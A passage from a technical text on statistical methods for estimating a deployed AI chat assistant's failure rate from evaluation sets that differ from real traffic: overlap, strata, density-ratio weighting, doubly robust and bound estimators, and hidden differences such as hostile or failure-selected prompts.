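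D'Amour and colleagues also work out what overlap implies about the data. Many statistical guarantees require strict overlap, meaning that every score lies between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. Under strict overlap, no classifier can tell the two groups, evaluation set and traffic, apart with accuracy above 1 − η. Strict overlap also limits how much the covariates can differ between the groups. If η = 0.1, the groups are the same size, and the covariates are independent, then the average difference between the groups' means can be at most 0.84 standard deviations with 10 covariates, 0.27 with 100 and 0.08 with 1,000. The tester needs only the lower limit on the score, and with that alone these figures rise slightly, to 0.89, 0.28 and 0.09. Strict overlap on 1,000 independent covariates therefore implies that the evaluation set already resembles traffic on nearly all of them.

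The limits are looser for covariates that are strongly correlated, as the numbers in an embedding often are. The tester may also not need overlap on every covariate. If failure depends only on a prompt's topic and difficulty, the evaluation set only has to cover the topics and difficulties found in traffic. D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for ways to remove information that predicts group membership but isn't needed to make the groups comparable. The line breaks in the auditor's web form are an example. However, the tester has to know which features are irrelevant to failure. Removing one that does affect failure replaces the overlap problem with a hidden difference between the evaluation set and traffic.

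### How far two safety benchmarks are from ordinary use

AdvBench and HarmBench are widely used collections of harmful requests, with 520 and 400 prompts respectively. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared them with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. She represented each prompt in two ways, by its distinctive words (TF-IDF) and by a neural embedding of its meaning.

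| Similarity | Distinctive words | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to real queries. This is partly because real use is so varied. Two real queries, such as a question about Python and a request for a recipe, can also have little in common, so low similarity to traffic doesn't by itself prove that the benchmarks leave out part of it. Kaur also compared the whole distributions using two standard distance measures, which confirmed that they were separate. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries, so combining them wouldn't come close to reproducing ordinary use.

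Kaur cautions that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, which is only part of what a deployed model receives. The results don't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. AdvBench could differ from ordinary traffic and still closely resemble the requests of people trying to misuse a model, as its designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

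She also points out that a benchmark result with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in traffic unless the tester assumes some link between the benchmark and traffic. All the failures could come from a kind of prompt that is very rare in the benchmark and very common in traffic. Subclassification relies on the assumptions set out earlier for that link, and here the overlap assumption fails.

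### Merging strata and borrowing strength

The simplest response to an empty stratum is to merge it with a neighbouring one. If the auditor's lowest stratum were empty, merging it with the second would apply the second stratum's failure rate of 1.7% to 40% of traffic, and the overall estimate would be 6.9%. If the model actually failed on 10% of the prompts in the lowest stratum, the true overall rate would be 8.6%. The auditor couldn't detect this error from the data, and the standard error wouldn't account for it.

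Small-area estimation is a more careful way of using information from other groups. Statisticians developed it for surveys that have too few respondents in some district or subgroup to give a reliable figure for it. A simple version pulls the observed rate towards a prior guess $p_0$. With y failures among n prompts, the estimate is

$$\tilde p=\frac{y+\kappa p_0}{n+\kappa},$$

where κ sets how many prompts the guess is worth. Suppose the failure rates in other strata suggest a guess of 5%, worth 20 prompts. Then the auditor's lowest stratum, with no failures among 20, gets an estimate of 2.5%. This is more believable than zero. But if the stratum is empty, the estimate is simply 5%, whatever κ is.

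Chan (2018), in *Applications of Small Area Estimation to Generalization With Subclassification by Propensity Scores*, applied small-area methods to sparse strata and used simulations to find when they beat conventional estimates. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, tested such methods on survey data by estimating how many Koreans in each of 14 sex-and-age groups used services such as YouTube. With 100 respondents, a model that shared information across groups was as accurate as separate estimates for each group from nearly 400.

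Kim then removed each group in turn and tried to predict it from the others. A model that used the pattern across ages and sexes had an average error of 11.1 percentage points with 50 respondents and 4.6 with 800. A model that could only pull a missing group towards the overall average still had an error of 12.6 points with 800 respondents, slightly worse than using the overall average itself. So borrowing from other strata can help with an empty stratum if failure rates follow a regular pattern that also holds in the empty one. The tester can't check whether it holds there without data from that stratum.

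The reported intervals can also understate the error. With no group removed, the better model's 95% intervals contained the true value 86% of the time with 50 respondents and only 82% with 800. More data narrowed the intervals but did not remove the model's bias.

### Narrowing the target

The tester can instead drop the uncovered traffic and estimate a failure rate for the rest. Chan and colleagues compare several ways to choose what to keep. A well-known rule for estimating treatment effects is to keep units with scores between about 0.1 and 0.9. In the Indiana trial, this halved the standard errors of some estimators but left a much smaller population. Keeping every school whose score fell within the range of the trial schools' scores removed only 12% of the population, but improved precision less consistently.

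The 0.1 cut-off doesn't suit prompts, because their scores depend on how much traffic the tester puts in the pool. In the earlier example with 100,000 traffic prompts, the cut-off would have discarded even the medical prompts, which the evaluation set over-represents. Using the range of the evaluation prompts' scores instead avoids this.

Whatever the rule, the estimate now describes a different population. Hedges finds this acceptable if the new population has a meaningful description, such as all of a state except its five most rural counties. "English-language questions without attachments" is meaningful in this sense, but "prompts with a score above 0.03" isn't, because a reader can't tell which users it leaves out. The tester should also report how much traffic the new population excludes, particularly if the excluded prompts are unusual and the model may be more likely to fail on them.

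### Collecting new prompts

If the budget allows, the best remedy is to add prompts that resemble the missing traffic to the evaluation set. Tipton recommends planning for coverage before a study begins, by dividing the population into strata with cluster analysis and recruiting from every stratum. A tester can cluster a traffic sample in the same way and commission prompts for each cluster.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that built a benchmark for requests in which its model can use tools, about 12% of its traffic. The benchmark matches traffic on subject area, number of tools, stage of the dialogue and number of steps. The tools were live systems belonging to other teams, so the benchmark checks the model's tool calls for correctness but does not run them. It therefore misses failures that would appear only after a call runs.

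Generating the missing prompts with a language model is cheaper, but the generated prompts may differ from real ones in ways that matter. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) reports that, for a search system in commercial use, synthetic queries averaged 10–20 words and real ones 7. Based on the synthetic queries, more than 90% of searches would need extra help from a language model, but only 27.8% of real searches did. Generated prompts can also inherit gaps from their source data. Kim tested simulated survey respondents whose source data included nobody under 19, so the simulated "teenagers" were all 19. Their answers were closer to those of real 19-year-olds than to those of teenagers in general.

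### Bounding the failure rate

Without new data or further assumptions, the tester can still say how high or low the overall failure rate could be. Let c be the share of traffic that the evaluation set covers and $p_c$ the failure rate there. The model might fail on none of the uncovered traffic or on all of it, so

$$c\,p_c\;\le\;\theta_T\;\le\;c\,p_c+(1-c).$$

If 20% of traffic is uncovered and the model fails on 0.5% of the rest, the overall rate is between 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.4% and 0.4% + 20% = 20.4%. The width of the range is exactly the uncovered share, so grading more prompts from the covered part won't narrow it. (These limits also treat the 0.5% as exact. In practice the tester has to add its sampling error.)

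In *The Role of Distributional Overlap on the Precision Gain of Bounds*, Chan (2021) traces this approach to the economist Charles Manski, who recommended starting with what the data alone can establish. For treatment effects, such worst-case bounds are so wide that they never show whether a treatment helps or harms. They are more useful for failure rates, because the lower limit alone can show that a model fails too often. If a developer has promised a failure rate below 0.3%, a lower limit of 0.4% shows that the model fails more often than promised, however it performs on the uncovered traffic.

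The upper limit of 20.4% is less useful, but an explicit assumption can lower it. If the tester assumes that the model fails at most ten times as often on uncovered traffic as on covered traffic, the limit becomes 0.4% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%. Readers who think ten is too optimistic can use a larger factor.

A small amount of graded data can replace that assumption. If experts grade the model's answers to 59 prompts drawn at random from the uncovered traffic and find no failures, the failure rate there is below 5% with 95% confidence, which again lowers the upper limit to 1.4%.

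## Weighting and outcome models as alternatives to strata

If the evaluation set covers traffic, a tester can estimate the failure rate in several ways without strata, using the same pooled data and the same three assumptions. These methods differ in what the tester has to model correctly and in how they perform when some kinds of prompt are scarce.

### Three other estimators

Density-ratio weighting, also called importance weighting, counts each evaluation prompt in proportion to how under-represented its kind is. The weight is the density ratio, which the tester can compute from the propensity score:

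$$w(x)=\frac{f_T(x)}{f_E(x)}=\frac{n_E}{n_T}\cdot\frac{1-e(x)}{e(x)},\qquad \hat\theta_W=\frac{\sum_{i\in E}w(x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_{i\in E}w(x_i)} .$$

Here E is the evaluation set and $y_i$ is the grade of prompt i. In the first section's health example, symptom questions made up 80% of the evaluation set and 30% of traffic, so each gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Each general question gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted failure rate is 0.8 × 0.375 × 40% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 10% = 19%, as before.

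Weighting needs accurate scores because each prompt's weight is calculated from the value of its score. Small errors matter most near zero, where estimating a score as 0.01 instead of 0.02 roughly doubles the prompt's weight. Strata depend only on how the scores rank the prompts, so errors in the values don't change the strata if the ranking is right.

An outcome model takes the opposite route and ignores the score. The tester uses the graded evaluation prompts to fit a model $\hat m(x)$ that predicts the probability of failure from the covariates, then averages its predictions over the traffic sample:

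$$\hat\theta_M=\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j\in T}\hat m(x_j).$$

An outcome model uses no weights, so no single prompt can receive a very large one. But its predictions have to be right for the prompts in traffic, including kinds that the evaluation set barely contains. If the longest evaluation prompt has 500 words, a regression will still return a seemingly precise prediction for a prompt of 5,000 words. Fitting an outcome model also requires looking at the grades, so the tester gives up Rubin's separation between design and outcomes.

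The third estimator combines the other two. It starts from the outcome model's average over traffic and adds a correction, the weighted average of the model's errors on the evaluation prompts:

$$\hat\theta_{DR}=\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j\in T}\hat m(x_j)+\frac{\sum_{i\in E}w(x_i)\,\{y_i-\hat m(x_i)\}}{\sum_{i\in E}w(x_i)} .$$

Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either the outcome model or the weights are right. If the outcome model is right, its errors average to zero for every kind of prompt, so it doesn't matter how the tester weights them. If the weights are right, the weighted errors measure how far off the outcome model is in traffic, and adding them corrects for this. The example below uses the health questions, with a wrong outcome model that predicts 34% for every question and wrong weights that are all 1.

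| Outcome model | Weights | Outcome model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 19% | 34% | 19% |
| Wrong | Right | 34% | 19% | 19% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 34% | 34% | 34% |

*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) develops outcome-model and doubly robust estimators for prediction models in general, using any measure of loss in place of failure. It also compares these estimators with weighting in simulations.

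It's worth computing more than one of these estimates. If the strata give a failure rate of 7% and the outcome model gives 12%, at least one is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because a hidden difference between the evaluation set and traffic would bias all the estimates, probably in the same direction.

### The bargain that strata make

Subclassification is a coarse form of weighting. Every evaluation prompt in a stratum gets the same weight, which is the stratum's share of traffic divided by its share of the evaluation set. In the auditor's example, the weight is 0.20/0.02 = 10 in the lowest stratum and 0.20/0.55 = 0.36 in the highest.

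Lunceford and Davidian (2004), in *Stratification and weighting via the propensity score*, compare stratification with weighting for estimating treatment effects. When estimating failure rates, averaging the weights within each stratum reduces the extreme ones, but it treats prompts in the same stratum as interchangeable, which is only approximately true. If the number of strata stays fixed, the resulting bias does not shrink as the evaluation set grows.

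An invented example shows how large this can be. Suppose the prompts in traffic are ranked by score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and the failure rate rises linearly with rank from 0% to 20%. The true failure rate in traffic is then 10%. If the number of evaluation prompts at each rank is proportional to the rank, the evaluation set has few prompts at the bottom and many at the top, and its raw failure rate is 13.3%.

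The density ratio has no upper limit here. A prompt 1% of the way up the ranking has a weight of 50, and a prompt 0.1% of the way up has a weight of 500. With five equal strata, every prompt in the bottom fifth has a weight of 5 instead. But the evaluation prompts in each stratum are still concentrated towards its riskier end, so the estimate is 0.24 percentage points too high on average.

| Evaluation prompts | Standard error | Bias from five strata | 95% intervals that contain the true rate |
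|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 points | 0.24 points | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.31 points | 0.24 points | 88% |
| 100,000 | 0.10 points | 0.24 points | 32% |

The bias hardly matters with 1,000 prompts, but with 100,000 it is more than twice the standard error, and about two thirds of the intervals miss the true rate. Ten strata would cut the bias to 0.07 points and twenty to 0.02.

### When one prompt dominates

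Without strata, a weighted estimate can depend almost entirely on a few prompts. The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of prompts if all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 as a single weight takes over.

Suppose half of traffic consists of requests to rewrite an email, and an evaluation set of 201 prompts contains just one such request. Weighting the set to match traffic gives that prompt half the total weight, 200 times as much as any other prompt. The effective sample size is about 4. If the model fails on 10 of the other 200 prompts, the estimated failure rate is 2.5% if it handles the email correctly and 52.5% if it doesn't.

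The auditor's strata do much better. Her 1,000 evaluation prompts have an effective sample size of 309. This is only a rough guide to precision, because the formula ignores the grades. (A random sample of 309 prompts with a 6.6% failure rate would have a standard error of 1.4 points. The auditor calculated 0.67, because most of her failures fell on prompts with small weights.)

A common remedy is to cap the weights. If no prompt may count more than 20 times as much as another, the two possible estimates become 4.5% and 13.6%, so the result is far more stable. But email requests then count as 9% of traffic instead of half.

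### Weighting by slices

Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *MANDOLINE*, argue that capping reduces the variance without removing its cause. The density ratio becomes extreme because it is computed from too many features, some of them unrelated to whether the model succeeds. In one of their examples, an irrelevant feature takes only positive values in the labelled data and only negative values in the target data. Every labelled example then has a density ratio of zero, so weighting gives an estimate of zero whatever the model's real performance. The line breaks in the auditor's web form would cause the same problem.

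In their method, Mandoline, the user writes "slicing functions", which are yes-or-no rules for ways the data might have changed. For a model that classifies the sentiment of a sentence, one rule might check for the word "not". Mandoline then estimates the density ratio from the rules' outputs alone. Because the rules can be unreliable, the user can also state how often each one is wrong, and the method corrects for that.

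Chen and colleagues tested Mandoline on text and image classifiers. When the slices captured the whole difference between the two data sets, its error was as low as a third of the error of standard weighting methods. When the slices were noisy and missed part of a large difference, its error was still as low as half of theirs. In one sentiment analysis test, it closely estimated accuracy drops of up to 23 percentage points.

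These classifiers were much simpler than a chat assistant, but they show that a short, deliberately chosen list of features can work better than a long one. An omitted feature can still become a hidden difference, and Chen and colleagues include a term for this in their error bound.

Many classifiers output a probability with each prediction. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that corrects those probabilities using labelled data weighted by the density ratio, then averages the expected performance over the production data. This makes it closer to an outcome model. In tests on more than 900 combinations of census data sets and models, it beat every alternative they tried. The first three authors work at NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software. The method requires running the classifier on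 production data, though, and a chat assistant doesn't normally output the probability that its answer is a failure.

### Weighting benchmark failures by how common each harm is

The simplest version for language models uses harm categories as the strata. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions, which treat every category as equally common. For each category, they propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by the category's share of real queries.

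To illustrate this, they took refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and category frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The table shows the results for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
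| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are only four percentage points apart, but unrefused sexual requests are almost ten times as common as unrefused violent ones. If the four categories don't overlap, they add up to about 1,280 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries, and 90% of those are for sexual content.

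The adjustment can change the ranking of models on the total across categories, although Yu and colleagues write that it preserves the ranking. It does preserve the ranking within a category, where it multiplies every model's rate by the same number. Across these four categories, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85.1% of requests on average and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 refuses 82.9%, so Opus looks safer. After the adjustment, Opus fails to refuse about 2,000 requests per 100,000 queries and Llama fails to refuse 1,370, because Llama refuses more of the sexual requests.

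These figures rest on a single covariate. They are right only if the model refuses real requests in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark's requests, and it may respond very differently to a user who asks for a romantic scene than to a benchmark prompt designed to break the rules. An unrefused request also isn't always harmful. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample, and they present the exercise to show that prevalence matters, not to estimate risk precisely. The exercise also doesn't account for severity, and one mishandled conversation about self-harm may matter more than hundreds of explicit stories.

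Strata can also group questions by difficulty instead of topic. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* used a language model to rewrite benchmark questions in different styles and dropped the versions that had lost necessary information. To keep the dropped versions from changing the mix of questions, the paper sorted the original questions into ten clusters by how well models had answered them on average, then reweighted the remaining versions to restore each cluster's original share. This wouldn't work directly for prompts from real use, because nobody has graded the answers to them.

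### Adding cheap signals

Expert grades are expensive, so a tester may have them for only part of the evaluation set. Zhang and colleagues show how to use cheaper information, such as scores from a judge model, that is available for every evaluation prompt. Let L be the random subset with expert grades. If a bar with a superscript w means an average weighted by the density ratio, and S is the cheap signal, their estimate is

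$$\hat\theta=\bar Y^{\,w}_L-\hat\beta\left(\bar S^{\,w}_L-\bar S^{\,w}_E\right).$$

If the judge scores the answers in L as worse than those in the whole evaluation set, then L probably has, by chance, a higher failure rate than the whole set, and the second term adjusts for this. The judge can be badly biased without biasing the estimate, because the same bias appears in both averages and cancels. The coefficient $\hat\beta$ affects only the estimate's precision.

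In large samples, using the signals multiplies the variance from expert grades alone by $1-(1-\pi)R^2$, where π is the share of prompts with expert grades and $R^2$ measures how well the signals explain the weighted grades. If experts grade a tenth of the prompts and $R^2$ is 0.5, the variance falls to 55% of its original value, as it would with about 1.8 times as many expert grades.

Zhang and colleagues prove this for a known, bounded density ratio, but testers have to estimate theirs. The paper's experiments cover only a related problem, how a model's accuracy varies with features such as difficulty, so the deployment-weighted estimate is untested on real data. The judge's scores reduce the noise from having few expert grades, but they can't make up for missing kinds of prompt, because the judge can only score answers to prompts in the evaluation set.

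### Good-looking weights with poor coverage

*Causal Judge Evaluation* warns about effective sample size. Its experiment reweighted responses rather than prompts, to test whether responses logged from an old model could show how good a new model is without running the new one. Each logged response was weighted by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one.

The old model was Llama 3.3 70B, answering 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The alternatives were a second copy of the same model, the same model with different instructions, a larger Llama model, and a version instructed to be unhelpful. For the three that differed from the original, the effective sample size was below 1% of the number of responses. Stabilizing the weights raised it to between 82% and 95%, which looks excellent.

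The estimates were still useless for comparing models, ordering pairs correctly 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Generating fresh responses from each model and scoring them with a calibrated judge ordered 94% of pairs correctly. A doubly robust combination did no better than the fresh responses alone, because the weighted part added mostly noise.

Part of the trouble was that the computed probabilities were unreliable. Even the copy of the original model had an effective sample size of 26%, when it should have been close to 100%. Coverage was also too low. Only 19–49% of the logged responses were ones the new models would typically write, and the paper recommends at least 70%. Stabilizing the weights made them more even but could not add the missing responses.

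Strata can mislead a tester in the same way. If the tester puts every evaluation prompt into a single stratum, all the weights equal 1 and the effective sample size is 100%, but the estimate is just the raw failure rate. A high effective sample size is therefore reassuring only if the covariates are also balanced.

The paper also derives a limit on precision that no choice of weights can avoid. Applied to prompts, it concerns any region that holds a share α of traffic and a share β of the evaluation set. If the grades in that region have standard deviation σ and there are n evaluation prompts, the standard error of a correctly weighted estimate is at least

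$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}} .$$

The auditor's lowest stratum has α = 0.2 and βn = 20. If the model's true failure rate were 5% throughout that stratum, σ would be 0.22 and the limit about 1.0 points. That is more than the 0.67 points she calculated for the whole estimate, because her calculation assumed no uncertainty about a stratum with no observed failures.

### When the auditor has only summary statistics

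All the estimators so far need individual prompts from traffic, or at least their covariates. An outside auditor may get only a few averages, for example that 20% of conversations are medical and 20% are long. Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026) develop methods for this situation in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*.

The simpler one, entropy balancing, dates from 2012. It looks for weights $p_i$ on the evaluation prompts that add up to 1 and make the weighted averages of the covariates equal the published ones. Many sets of weights can do this, so the method picks the most even set, which minimizes $\sum_i p_i\log p_i$. The solution has the form

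$$p_i\propto\exp\{\lambda^{\top}\Phi(x_i)\},$$

where Φ(x) lists the features whose averages the auditor knows, and λ takes whatever value makes the averages match. The resulting estimate is correct in large samples if either the failure rate or the logarithm of the density ratio is a linear function of those features.

If neither is linear, matching the averages isn't enough. In the invented example below, the evaluation set has equal numbers of all four kinds of prompt. The other two columns each have 20% medical prompts and 20% long ones.

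| Kind of prompt | Failure rate | Share after entropy balancing | True share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long medical | 40% | 4% | 15% |
| Short medical | 5% | 16% | 5% |
| Long, other topics | 5% | 16% | 5% |
| Short, other topics | 5% | 64% | 75% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **6.4%** | **10.25%** |

The published averages don't show that most medical prompts are long, so the method gives long medical prompts, the riskiest kind, about a quarter of their proper weight. This would cause no error if length and medical content each added a fixed amount to the failure rate, because the overall rate would then depend only on the two averages.

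Sheng and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. When an interaction between two covariates affected the density ratio, entropy balancing reduced the error from about 5 percentage points to 1.8 with 500 people in the study and 250 in the target population. With 1,000 in each, the error was 1.9 points, and the share of 95% confidence intervals containing the true value fell from 88% to 76% because the intervals were narrower but the error had not shrunk.

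Their new method lets the analyst choose a different form for the density ratio, including interactions without published averages. It fits that form to match the published averages, allowing for their sampling error. With the right form, the error in these simulations almost disappeared. The form can have at most one more unknown parameter than there are published averages. If it has fewer than this maximum, a statistical test can check whether it fits, using only covariates and not outcomes.

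They tried both methods on American cancer records, using 3,140 breast cancer patients from high-income areas to estimate mortality among 1,395 from low-income areas, whose true mortality was known. Entropy balancing on six covariates gave an estimate that was closer than the raw figure but still off. They then considered three interactions with tumour size. The test rejected two but did not reject the interaction with age. The estimate that included this interaction was close to the true mortality.

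A form can be wrong even if a test fails to reject it, and the new method was about as biased as entropy balancing in further simulations that used the wrong form. An auditor who can negotiate for data should ask for counts of the important combinations, such as long medical prompts, before relying on a model to infer them. In the example above, one such count would have been enough to recover the correct 10.25%.

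## Hidden differences between evaluation prompts and traffic

A hidden difference is an unmeasured feature that affects whether the model fails and is more common in either the evaluation prompts or the traffic. It can cause strata, weights and outcome models to give the wrong failure rate.

In *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017) describe a well-known medical example of how hidden differences can mislead. A 1990 review of observational studies found strong support for the idea that carotenoids in the diet reduce lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomized trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who received beta carotene, a carotenoid. They think the most probable reason for the conflict is that the observational studies had not controlled well enough for other differences between people.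 For example, people who take vitamins tend to be healthier and better off already.

Evaluation prompts can differ from traffic in the same way if the tester doesn't record a feature that matters. They can also differ because someone chose prompts that an earlier model failed on, and this difference is harder to correct.

### Features that nobody recorded

A tester usually knows a prompt's language, length and topic, but not why somebody sent it. The tester can also infer little about the user's circumstances from the wording, and a prompt taken out of its conversation loses whatever the earlier messages established. For instance, a reader who hadn't seen the Ash user explain their private code of shapes and colours couldn't understand it.

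*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the safety of a model's answer depends on the user's circumstances. The researchers collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general health and finance questions. A judge model scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user described in a profile written by health and finance professionals. For highly vulnerable users, such as those with debt, chronic illness and isolation, the scores fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with low vulnerability, the scores stayed about the same or rose slightly.

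Real users often say something about themselves, which might help the model give safer advice. So Kempermann and colleagues added as many as five facts from the user's profile to each prompt. The scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but the judge's scores with and without the profile still differed by about one point. Choosing better facts would probably not have closed this gap, because the five facts that users said they were most likely to mention were nearly the same five that professionals considered most relevant.

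The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because nobody checked the judge against human experts and each theme had only three profiles per vulnerability level. But the gaps were in the same direction for all three models and in both domains. That direction also matches Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's finding that a judge rated more ChatGPT conversations as high-risk after seeing the user's history.

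A grader who doesn't know the user's circumstances gives an answer the same grade whoever asked. Subclassification can still estimate the failure rate by that grader's standard, but the estimate leaves out harm that can be recognized only by knowing those circumstances. To take them into account, a grader needs a user profile for every evaluation prompt. Most prompts don't have one, so the tester would have to add profiles in roughly the proportions found among real users.

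### The bias inside a stratum

The error from a hidden yes-or-no feature has a simple formula. Within one stratum, let $u_E$ and $u_T$ be the shares of evaluation prompts and of traffic that have the feature. Let $r_1$ be the model's failure rate on prompts with the feature and $r_0$ its rate on prompts without it, and assume that these two rates are the same in both collections. The stratum's failure rates are then

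$$p_j=r_0+u_E(r_1-r_0),\qquad p_j^T=r_0+u_T(r_1-r_0),$$

and subtracting one from the other gives the bias:

$$p_j-p_j^T=(u_E-u_T)(r_1-r_0).$$

This is the formula from the first section for two kinds of health question, applied within a stratum to kinds the tester can't tell apart. The bias in the overall estimate is the average of the biases within strata, weighted by each stratum's share of traffic. VanderWeele and Arah (2011), in *Unmeasured Confounding for General Outcomes, Treatments, and Confounders*, prove more general versions for treatment effects. Their results hold however the researcher adjusted for the measured covariates, so switching from strata to weights doesn't remove the bias.

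The auditor's worked example shows how large the bias can be. She estimated that the chat assistant makes a serious factual error on 6.6% of traffic. More than half of that estimate came from the top stratum, where the model failed on 20% of the evaluation prompts. Suppose that half of those prompts are hostile, meaning an expert wrote them to trick the model, perhaps by slipping in a false premise. Suppose also that only 5% of the traffic in that stratum is hostile, and that no covariate records the difference.

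| Prompts in the top stratum | Failure rate | Share of evaluation prompts | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 38% | 50% | 5% |
| Not hostile | 2% | 50% | 95% |
| **Failure rate of the stratum** | | **20%** | **3.8%** |

The bias in the stratum is 0.45 × 36 = 16.2 percentage points. A fifth of traffic belongs to the stratum, so the overall estimate is 3.2 points too high. The true failure rate is 3.4%, about half of what the auditor reports.

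She could not detect this problem from her data, because hostile and ordinary questions can have the same language, topic and length, so every balance check still passes. Both of her 95% intervals, 5.3% to 7.9% and 5.6% to 10.4%, exclude the true rate. With ten times as many evaluation prompts, the usual standard error would fall from 0.67 to about 0.2 percentage points, and she would be even more confident in the wrong number. Frauen and colleagues make a similar point about a biased judge model, where more judged examples only make the biased estimate more precise.

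Hidden differences can also make the estimate too low. Experts tend to write complete questions, whereas users may leave out a detail the answer depends on. If 10% of the traffic in the lowest stratum left out such a detail, none of the evaluation prompts did, and the model failed on 30% of these incomplete questions, the stratum's true failure rate would be at least 3% instead of the observed zero. That would add at least 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate.

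### Prompts chosen because a model failed on them

Developers often build tests from prompts that their existing models handled badly, as OpenAI did with production conversations. This selects prompts using a variable closely related to the outcome. An earlier model's failure reflects some bad luck and everything that made the prompt difficult, including features nobody could name. Many of the same prompts are likely to be difficult for the new model too.

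Take all the traffic with some given covariates, and let F = 1 if the earlier model failed on a prompt and Y = 1 if the new model does. If the evaluation set contains only prompts with F = 1, its failure rate differs from the rate in traffic by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[YF]}{\mathbb{E}[F]}-\mathbb{E}[Y]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,F)}{P(F=1)} .$$

For example, out of 1,000 prompts of one kind in traffic, the earlier model might fail on 50 and the new model on 40, with both failing on 20 of the same prompts. The new model's failure rate is then 4% in traffic but 20/50 = 40% on prompts that the earlier model failed, ten times as high. If the new model's training had focused on these failures, the covariance could be negative, and the failure rate estimated from the evaluation set would be too low.

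The earlier model's failures are a valid covariate, because they don't depend on the new model's answers. Recording them doesn't fix the estimate, though, because prompts that the earlier model handled well can't be in the evaluation set, which violates the overlap assumption. If the tester knows that the earlier model fails on 5% of this traffic, then both models fail on 0.05 × 40% = 2% of the traffic, but the new model could fail on none or all of the other 95%. The tester has to add prompts that the earlier model got right. In the example, the new model fails on 2.1% of those prompts, and they account for half of its failures.

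*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) derives the same formula for a related practice and measures how much weighting can correct. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. To test whether the answer follows from the reasoning, researchers change a step and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Some analyses include only questions the model originally answered correctly, which selects on success instead of failure.

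Pan and Pan avoided this restriction by using arithmetic tasks, for which a program can compute the right answer after any change, so they could compare the selected tasks with the full set. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 got 515 of 1,000 original tasks right. When one intermediate value was changed, it updated its answer correctly in 50.7% of all tasks, but in 58.1% of those it had originally got right. The selection raised the estimate by 7.4 percentage points.

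They then weighted the selected tasks to correct for the selection, measuring each task's difficulty by the number of operations that could be changed in it. Weights from a logistic model removed 23% of the gap, and weights estimated separately for each number of operations removed 34%. The effective sample size under the logistic model was 472 out of 515, which would have reassured someone who didn't know the true rate.

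A single covariate is a weak basis for weighting, and better measures of difficulty might have removed more of the gap. Pan and Pan also tested three other models. The gap was 6.0 points for one and too small to distinguish from zero for the other two. In most evaluations, however, the researcher can't score the excluded cases and so can't tell how much of the gap remains.

### How much adjustment recovers

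With the right covariates, adjustment can work much better. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, compared an adjusted estimate with one from a randomized experiment. They randomly divided 445 psychology students into two experiments. In the first, they randomly assigned each student to a short training session in mathematics or vocabulary. In the second, students chose which session to attend. Both experiments used the same sessions and the same test, so they differed only in whether students were assigned to a session or chose it.

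Before the training, the researchers measured 25 covariates, including the students' ability in both subjects, anxiety about mathematics and preferred subject. They used propensity scores to adjust the results for the students who had chosen their training. The table shows the effect of each kind of training, estimated by stratifying on the propensity score, in points on the part of the test that covered the same subject.

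| Estimate | Mathematics | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Chance decided (the benchmark) | 4.01 | 8.25 |
| Students chose, no adjustment | 5.01 | 9.00 |
| Students chose, strata from all covariates | 3.72 | 8.15 |
| Students chose, strata from sex, age, marital status and ethnicity | 4.84 | 8.77 |

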